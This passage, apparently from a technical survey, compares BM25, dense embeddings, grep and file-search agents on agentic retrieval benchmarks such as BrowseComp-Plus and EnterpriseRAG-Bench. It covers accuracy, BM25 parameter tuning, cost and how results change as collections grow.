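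Agents normally answer BrowseComp questions by searching the live web, where researchers can't swap the retriever. Chen and colleagues replaced the web with a fixed collection. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it find web pages that support every clue. Fourteen students spent over 400 hours checking the pages, which left 830 questions. To add plausible wrong documents, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches and collected the pages Google returned. The final collection has 100,195 documents with a mean length of 5,179 words. Each question has about six evidence documents on average.

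The agent's search tool returns five documents at a time and shows only the first 512 tokens of each. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding. The same change of retriever raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy even more, from 15.5% to 36.1%.

Repeated searching still helped BM25 a lot. When Chen and colleagues searched once with the full question, BM25's top 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence documents and Qwen3's contained 47.7%. GPT-5 made about 23 searches per question with BM25, which returned at most 116 documents in total, and these included 61.7% of the evidence. With Qwen3, the results included 79.0%. Repeated searching therefore reduced Qwen3's advantage from about ten times as much evidence to less than a third more.

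### Pi-Serini

*Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) tested whether BM25 had done badly only because of its configuration. Its agent, Pi-Serini, has three tools. The search tool retrieves up to 1,000 documents, stores the ranking and shows excerpts from the first five. A second tool shows further results from a stored ranking, ten at a time by default, and a third opens a document 200 lines at a time. The agent has five minutes per question. After three and a half minutes, the program blocks the tools and prompts the model to answer.

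Hsu and colleagues also regraded Chen and colleagues' GPT-5 answers with their own judge, another language model, and the scores were slightly higher than the original judge's.

| System | Retriever | Correct | Searches per question | Cost of the full test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original agent, GPT-5 | BM25 | 58.3% | 23.2 | $400 |
| Original agent, GPT-5 | Qwen3-Embedding, 8B | 73.0% | 21.7 | $361 |
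| Pi-Serini, GPT-5 | BM25 | 74.6% | 11.1 | $95 |
| Pi-Serini, GPT-5.5 | BM25 | 83.1% | 13.5 | $292 |
| Pi-Serini, Claude Opus 4.7 | BM25 | 69.8% | 6.8 | $247 |
| Pi-Serini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | BM25 | 68.1% | 26.1 | $29 |

One reason GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.7 is that it dropped wrong guesses, as the question about the artist's school shows. GPT-5.5 first guessed that the hometown was Warrington. When searches based on that guess failed, it searched for the population and the spelling date, identified the town as Crawley, and found the artist from there. Opus 4.7 picked a musician who appeared in an early result and kept searching for his hometown and training, so its additional searches didn't correct the wrong guess.

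### Why k1 = 25 and b = 1 suit long documents

The original agent used BM25 with $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, the defaults of its search software. Pi-Serini uses $k_1 = 25$ and $b = 1$. Both settings affect the fraction by which BM25 multiplies each query word's IDF. These are the fraction's values for some invented documents in a collection with an average length of 5,200 words:

| Document length | Occurrences of the word | k1 = 0.9, b = 0.4 | k1 = 25, b = 1 |
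| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,300 words | 1 | 1.17 | 3.59 |
| 5,200 words | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5,200 words | 20 | 1.82 | 11.56 |
| 52,000 words | 7 | 1.19 | 0.71 |

With the defaults, seven mentions of a word in a 52,000-word document count slightly more than one mention in a 1,300-word page, even though the word is nearly six times as frequent in the page. Huge documents contain almost any word a few times, so they crowd the top of the ranking. With $b$ at 1, only the frequency relative to length matters, and the huge document would need 40 mentions to match the page's one.

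The high $k_1$ delays saturation. In a document of 5,200 words, a single mention may be in passing, while 20 mentions suggest that the document is about the subject. The default settings give 20 mentions less than twice the credit of one, while Pi-Serini's give them nearly 12 times the credit. Such a high value doesn't suit every collection. In Robertson and Walker's 1994 trials, even raising $k_1$ from 2 to 10 lowered average precision.

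On 100 of the benchmark's questions, with GPT-5.4 as the agent, the new settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. The share of evidence documents whose excerpts the agent saw rose from 51% to 70%. Accuracy was 81% with $k_1 = 16$, so the exact value of $k_1$ isn't critical.

### Limits of the comparison

Hsu and colleagues didn't run a dense retriever in Pi-Serini, so the scores of 74.6% and 73.0% compare whole systems rather than just retrievers. The difference is about 13 questions, which could be due to chance. A dense retriever would probably also benefit from some of Pi-Serini's tools. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy with Qwen3 rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The results show that BM25 can support a very good agent, but not that it is as good as Qwen3 for that purpose.

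The BM25 settings were also tuned on 100 of the benchmark's own questions. This probably inflates the result only a little, judging by a test with a smaller agent, gpt-oss-20b. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports 25.9% accuracy with the default settings and 50.6% with the best settings for this benchmark ($k_1 = 10$, $b = 1$). Settings that other researchers had chosen for MS MARCO's long documents ($k_1 = 3.8$, $b = 0.87$) achieved about three quarters of that gain, reaching 44.3%.

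Hsu and colleagues' recall figures are more misleading. They report that Pi-Serini with GPT-5 "surfaced" 90.5% of the evidence, compared with 79.0% for the original agent with Qwen3. But the 90.5% counts every document in the stored lists of up to 1,000 results, most of which the model never saw, while the 79.0% counts only the five results shown after each search. If we count only the excerpts the model saw, Pi-Serini's recall was 62.7%, well below Qwen3's 79.0% and about the same as in the original BM25 run.

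The longer lists seem to have contributed little to the higher accuracy. GPT-5 used the browsing tool only about once in every five questions. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, lengthening the stored list from 5 to 1,000 documents raised the surfaced share from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share the model saw never exceeded 74.7%. The higher accuracy more likely came from the better BM25 settings and the ability to open documents, which GPT-5 did about four times per question.

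### Both retrievers in the same agent

Meng and colleagues made the missing comparison, though with smaller models. They tested gpt-oss-20b with each of five retrievers on two versions of the BrowseComp-Plus corpus, one made up of whole documents and the other of 2.8 million passages of at most 250 words. The agent saw the first 512 tokens of each document. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

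| Retriever | Type | Passages | Documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25, default settings | Lexical | 57.2 | 25.9 |
| BM25, k1 = 10 and b = 1 | Lexical | not tested | 50.6 |
| SPLADE-v3 | Learned sparse | 51.6 | 47.6 |
| ColBERTv2 | Multi-vector | 52.1 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 8B | Dense | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| RepLLaMA, 7B | Dense | 40.6 | 36.3 |

BM25 needed no tuning to beat Qwen3 by more than 15 points on passages, because passages of similar length hardly need length normalization. This result reverses the original benchmark's and is much better evidence for BM25 than Pi-Serini's score. With a second agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, BM25 again beat Qwen3 on passages (44.5% to 35.7%) but scored slightly below SPLADE and ColBERT.

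Part of the reason is the way agents write queries. A typical query from gpt-oss-20b, for a question about a football match, was `"90+7" attendance 61700`. Queries like this suit BM25 better than they suit embedding models trained on natural questions. Meng and colleagues had a language model turn each query into a full question, using the agent's latest reasoning as context. This raised Qwen3's accuracy from 41.7% to 45.9% and lowered BM25's from 57.2% to 55.7%, so query style explains only about a third of the gap.

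Reranking helped every retriever it was tried with. When a 3-billion-parameter reranker reordered the top 50 passages, gpt-oss-20b reached 68.9% with BM25 and 55.9% with Qwen3. The BM25 score is close to the 70.1% that GPT-5, a far stronger model, achieved with Qwen3 in the original test.

BM25 also did well in *SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent called DR Tulu on 1,200 questions about scientific papers. For half of the questions, the agent had to find one particular paper. It succeeded 81.2% of the time with BM25, 63.0% with a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the GTE family and 49.3% with ReasonIR, a dense model trained for queries that need reasoning. For the other half, the agent had to find background reading on a topic, and GTE was slightly ahead of BM25, with a weighted recall of 33.0% against 30.7%.

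Hu and colleagues blame DR Tulu's keyword queries for the dense models' poor results on the first kind of question. But SearchR1, an agent that writes its queries in natural language, also did twice as well with BM25 (35.0%) as with GTE (17.5%). The questions favor word matching because they quote the titles of related papers. The dense models also had to compress each paper, 13,376 tokens on average, into a single vector.

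In programming, the choice of retriever made little difference. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) tested an agent on 96 file-editing tasks. The share in which it edited exactly the right files varied by about four percentage points, whether the agent used a lexical index, a dense index, a system that chose between them, or a terminal with grep, a text-search program. On a subset of 30 tasks, that share ranged from 3% to 30% depending on the language model.

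### Agents that search raw text

An agent with grep needs no index or ranking formula. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long chat histories. The study tested ten combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that runs the model's tools. When results went straight into the model's prompt, grep scored higher in all ten. The largest gap was 86.2% to 62.9% and the smallest was 76.7% to 75.0%.

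This advantage was less consistent when the software instead saved the results to a file that the model had to open. Embedding search then won in five of the ten combinations, and GPT-5.4 with grep fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. The harness mattered about as much as the search method, since Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in one harness and 76.7% in another. The researchers' own harness also started every question with 15 results from embedding search, so its grep scores don't come from grep alone.

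Li and colleagues also ran their raw-text agent from *Beyond Semantic Similarity* on BrowseComp-Plus. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it answered 80.0% of the questions using terminal commands, and the same model answered 69.0% using Qwen3-Embedding. On 100 questions, the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 32% with BM25, 45% with Qwen3, 61% with only grep and a file reader, and 73% with a full terminal.

The terminal agents did better without finding more documents. GPT-5.4 nano found 28% of the answer-bearing documents with the terminal and 57% with Qwen3. Sonnet answered 176 questions correctly only with the terminal, and for 142 of these, Qwen3 had returned at least one document containing the answer. A terminal lets an agent search inside a document for a name or date and read the surrounding lines. The benchmark's standard search tool shows only the beginning of each document, so part of the gain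 probably comes from access to the rest of the text.

Raw-text search depends on a capable model and a manageable collection. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later reimplemented it with an open 30-billion-parameter agent, which scored 22.2% on the same questions, compared with 34.7% for BM25. Li and colleagues' agent got much worse as they added documents, and *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) found that switching an agent from raw files to BM25 added 32.5 points on a large collection.

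### Boolean filters with BM25 and embeddings

Wang and colleagues' system, Sieve, lets the agent set strict conditions that pages must meet before they are ranked. An agent looking for government heatwave plans can require "heatwave plan" in the title, "school closure" in a section and a date after 2020, and exclude titles containing "workplace safety". BM25, an embedding model or a fusion of the two then ranks the pages that qualify. The agent sees each page's headings and a short excerpt, and opens only the section it needs.

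The table shows the percentage of BrowseComp-Plus questions that the same 30-billion-parameter agent answered correctly. The embedding model is BGE-base, and the last column uses reciprocal rank fusion to merge the rankings.

| Tools | BM25 | Embeddings | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, open whole pages | 34.7 | 36.5 | 33.7 |
| Search, open sections | 30.6 | 30.1 | 34.9 |
| Boolean filter and search, open sections | 33.6 | 34.6 | 37.2 |

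The filter improved results with all three rankings, by 2 to 5 points. Merging BM25 with embeddings hurt results when the agent opened whole pages and helped when it opened sections, so a fusion rule that works with one set of tools may not work with another. The best result, 37.2%, is only 0.7 points above embeddings with whole pages, but Sieve reached it using about a fifth less text. On two sets of Wikipedia questions, Sieve beat BM25 with whole pages by 1.6 and 3.1 points, both statistically significant differences.

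Agents set conditions that no page met in 37% to 54% of Sieve's searches, depending on the collection. When this happens, Sieve looks for pages that meet some of the conditions, and if there are none, it ranks the whole collection with BM25. Without this fallback, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell by 6.4 points.

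## EnterpriseRAG-Bench: accuracy as the collection grows

Retrieval experiments normally use a collection of one size, but a company's collection keeps growing. *BM25 Wins at Scale* measured how growth affects BM25, dense retrieval and an agent that searches raw files. It kept the questions and the right documents fixed and added up to half a million other documents. In the largest collection, BM25 was about 20 points ahead of both alternatives. It already led dense retrieval by nearly 17 points in the smallest collection, so growth explains only a small part of its final lead over dense retrieval.

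### An invented company

The documents come from *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, a benchmark that Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built at the search company Onyx. They used language models to write the internal records of an invented AI company, Redwood Inference. Slack discussions and emails make up more than three quarters of the 512,000 documents, and the rest are tickets, shared files, meeting transcripts, sales records, code reviews and wiki pages. Sun and colleagues also deliberately misfiled some documents and added near-copies with changed facts.

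Language models wrote the 500 questions too. Basic lookups make up 175 of them, and another 125 are "semantic" questions, which avoid the wording of the document that answers them. Others require using several documents, choosing between contradictory versions, or recognizing that the collection has no answer. Sun and colleagues checked the labels by searching with BM25, embeddings and an agent, and discarded questions for which these searches exposed a labeling error. This should limit the bias toward word matching that affected some BEIR datasets.

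A language model grades each answer. If the answer agrees with the reference, its score is the percentage of the reference's facts that it contains, so an answer with three of four facts gets 75. Otherwise it scores zero.

### From 1,144 to 511,959 documents

The smallest collection contains the 722 documents needed for the answers, 326 "traps", 99 "lures" and two overview pages, minus five duplicates. A trap is about the right subject but gives the wrong version, date or decision. A lure looks relevant to a question that the collection can't answer. The researchers then added the other documents in a fixed random order, making each collection about 1.25 times as large as the one before, which gave 28 sizes in all.

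The misleading documents come from the benchmark itself, so the largest collection is the whole benchmark. Including these documents from the start makes the small collections much harder to search than random samples of the same size. Scores therefore probably fall less as the collection grows than they would if the misleading documents were added gradually.

One model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered for every method. BM25 and the dense retriever searched the same chunks of up to 1,200 tokens and passed the top five to the model. The file agent had no index. It could list folders, find files that contain an exact string, and read the first 8,000 characters of a file, with a limit of 80 model calls per question. The researchers ran the three methods at some of the 28 sizes:

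| Documents | Tokens | BM25 | Dense retrieval | File agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 2,254 | 3.0 million | 71.4 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 million | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
| 21,614 | 25.6 million | 64.9 | 44.2 | 62.6 |
| 42,587 | 50.2 million | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 131,876 | 154.7 million | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 600.8 million | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

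According to the paper, BM25 overtakes the file agent at about 10 million tokens. This figure is rounded, and the true crossover could be fairly far from it, because BM25 led by only 2.3 points at 25.6 and 50.2 million tokens and the 95% interval for a single score is about seven points wide. The file agent's large loss came between 131,876 documents and the full collection, where its score fell by 20 points.

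BM25's lead over dense retrieval grew from 16.6 points to about 20 by the time the collection reached 21,614 documents, then hardly changed. But dense retrieval lost about half of its original score, compared with a third for BM25.

*SAG2* (Wu, Liang and Li, 2026) repeated the BM25 runs at nine of the collection sizes, and every score was within 2.1 points of the original. It also reported that the share of the right documents that BM25 ranked in its top five fell from 90% in the smallest collection to 62% in the largest, because more of the other documents contained the words in the questions.

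### Cost per question

BM25 used about 5,800 tokens per question, and dense retrieval used about 4,900. Nearly all of these tokens were in the prompt, which included five chunks, so token use didn't grow with the collection. The file agent used 226,000 tokens per question in the smallest collection, 39 times as many as BM25, and 343,000 at 21,614 documents. In the full collection, it used 895,000 per question on a sample of 150 questions.

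At full size, the file agent reached its call limit on 31% of the questions, compared with less than 7% at sizes up to 42,587 documents. A higher limit would probably help somewhat, but the agent's accuracy also fell on questions where it stopped within the limit.

Graph-based systems do most of their computation before the first question, because a language model extracts names and relationships from every chunk, while BM25 builds its index without a model. HippoRAG 2, a graph-based system, used 724 million tokens to index 131,876 documents. The researchers estimate that LightRAG, another graph-based system, would need 102 billion tokens to index the full collection, which would take about four years on a single model server.

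### The same agent with BM25

The file agent might have failed on the full collection because it couldn't find the right documents or because it couldn't use them well. To find out which, the researchers replaced the agent's file tools with a BM25 search tool. The tool returned five chunks per search, and the agent could open the documents they came from. The model and the limit of 80 calls stayed the same. The agent's first search had to use the user's original question, so it began with exactly the results that plain BM25 would have returned.

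| System, on 150 questions | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 511,959 documents | Right documents found, full size | Tokens per question, full size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25, one search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 65.6% | 5,800 |
| File agent | 87.1 | 36.9 | 36.8% | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 72.4% | 101,000 |

At full size, adding BM25 raised the agent's score by 32.5 points (95% interval 24 to 41) and cut its token use to about a ninth. Finding documents was the main problem. The file agent scored 85.9 when it found at least one right document, but it found one on only 39% of the questions, compared with 72% for a single BM25 search and 78% for the agent with BM25.

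The file agent's search tool helps explain this, because it returned at most 30 file names and didn't rank them. In a collection of half a million documents, a fairly common word can occur in thousands of files, and the agent has to guess which ones to open.

The control shows that an agent needs a ranked search over the whole collection, but it doesn't show that the ranking has to come from BM25, because the agent had no embedding search tool. Wu and colleagues compared BM25 with embedding search on questions from the MuSiQue dataset that require several Wikipedia passages. With one search, BM25 found 54.5% of the evidence in its top ten results and the embedding model BGE-Large found 64.1%. With an agent that could search up to three times, the figures were 83.9% and 84.2%. Repeated searching nearly eliminated the difference on MuSiQue, but BM25 kept a large lead in some of the agent tests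 on BrowseComp-Plus.

How far accuracy falls also depends on which file agent is used. Sun and colleagues tested one that used GPT-5.4 and ordinary terminal commands on the full collection, with up to ten minutes per question. It answered 60.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.8% when the same model received BM25's top ten documents, but its answers contained more of the required facts (61.1% against 56.0%). The software around the model also matters. On 150 questions in the smallest collection, Qwen3.6-27B scored 86.3 in the researchers' own file agent and 43.9 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

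File search is useful when an answer is spread over many documents. With 42,587 documents in the collection, the original file agent scored 56 on questions that ask for every relevant document, while BM25 scored 27. These questions can depend on up to ten documents, but BM25 supplied only five chunks.

### Reworded questions

The researchers suggest that BM25 benefits from exact names and terms in the questions, and they tested this by paraphrasing about 150 questions. In the smallest collection, BM25 then scored 63.9, dense retrieval 51.8 and the file agent 73.3. BM25 led dense retrieval by 12 points, somewhat less than in the main test, and the file agent led BM25 by 9 points instead of 3. Being able to retry with other words probably helped the agent.

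The results were similar at 2,254 documents, the only other size tested. Paraphrases tend to keep project names, since changing them would change the question. This test therefore doesn't cover an employee who has forgotten the project's name.

Sun and colleagues ran their semantic questions, which are a harder test of wording, on the full collection. They used a different embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072-dimensional vectors. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers, and the table shows the percentage that were correct.

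| Questions | BM25 | Embeddings | Terminal agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 500 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Basic (175) | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| Semantic (125) | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |

BM25 scored 35 points lower on the semantic questions than on the basic ones, twice the drop for embeddings. It still scored 12 points higher than embeddings on questions designed to favor them.

### Would a better embedding model win?

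*BM25 Wins at Scale* used the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model, with 0.6 billion parameters, for dense retrieval. That choice alone is unlikely to explain BM25's lead, since OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large also scored 17 points below BM25 in Sun and colleagues' study. But OpenAI released that model in 2024, and neither study tested an embedding model that was among the best in 2026.

Sun and colleagues suspect that embedding models do badly here because they were trained on public text, which contains few support tickets or sales records and none of this company's project names. This is consistent with DPR's trouble with obscure names in Sciavolino and colleagues' test. Any private company's documents would cause the same problem, so the benchmark is probably realistic in this respect.

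The misleading documents may also give BM25 an advantage. A trap has nearly the same meaning as the right document, and a single wrong date barely changes an embedding. For 90 questions, the researchers found 115 traps and 100 lures among the dense retriever's top ten results in the full collection, almost a quarter of those results. There is no comparable count for BM25, which can also rank a trap highly when the trap repeats the question's words.

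The benchmark's documents may also be too much alike. Sun and colleagues compared them with Onyx's own company data. In both, a document had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to its ten nearest neighbors. But documents from different topic clusters had a similarity of 0.50 in the benchmark and 0.36 in the real data. Sun and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because a retriever easily discards documents on other topics. But they haven't shown that BM25's lead would be the same at a real company.

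### Combining BM25 with other methods

*BM25 Wins at Scale* didn't test a hybrid. Dense retrieval was much weaker than BM25 on this collection, so merging their results with default reciprocal rank fusion could well have scored lower than BM25 alone, as it did on the argument collection in *Balancing the Blend*.

*AtlasNav* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more elaborate hybrid, in which an agent searches with BM25 and four sets of embeddings. The embeddings represent each document's topic, the people and things in it, its events, and the relationships it describes. A trained model sets the weight of each of the five rankings for each question, and a weighted form of reciprocal rank fusion merges them. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, AtlasNav scored 87.0 on the full collection. A commercial system from Mixedbread with Claude Opus 5 scored 86.6 but found 94% of the right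 documents, compared with 87% for AtlasNav.

These scores are far above the 50.5 for a single BM25 search with a 27-billion-parameter model, but these systems also used different language models and could search repeatedly, so the comparison doesn't show how much the embeddings contributed. AtlasNav was weakest on questions that need many documents, scoring 59 on questions about a whole project and 67 on questions that ask for every relevant document.

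Wu and colleagues improved on BM25 without embeddings. Their system, SAG2, has a model estimate the probability that each of BM25's top 100 results contains a fact the answer needs. It then selects up to 20 terms from the best results, runs a separate BM25 search for each term, and repeats the process once. This resembles Okapi's query expansion, but with a model checking the first results.

SAG2 scored 77.3 in the smallest collection and 62.5 in the largest, while Wu and colleagues' own BM25 runs scored 74.4 and 50.2 with the same answering model and about the same amount of text in the prompt. Judging the candidates cost about $6.29 per 1,000 questions at full size. This cost hardly changed as the collection grew because the number of candidates per question is capped.
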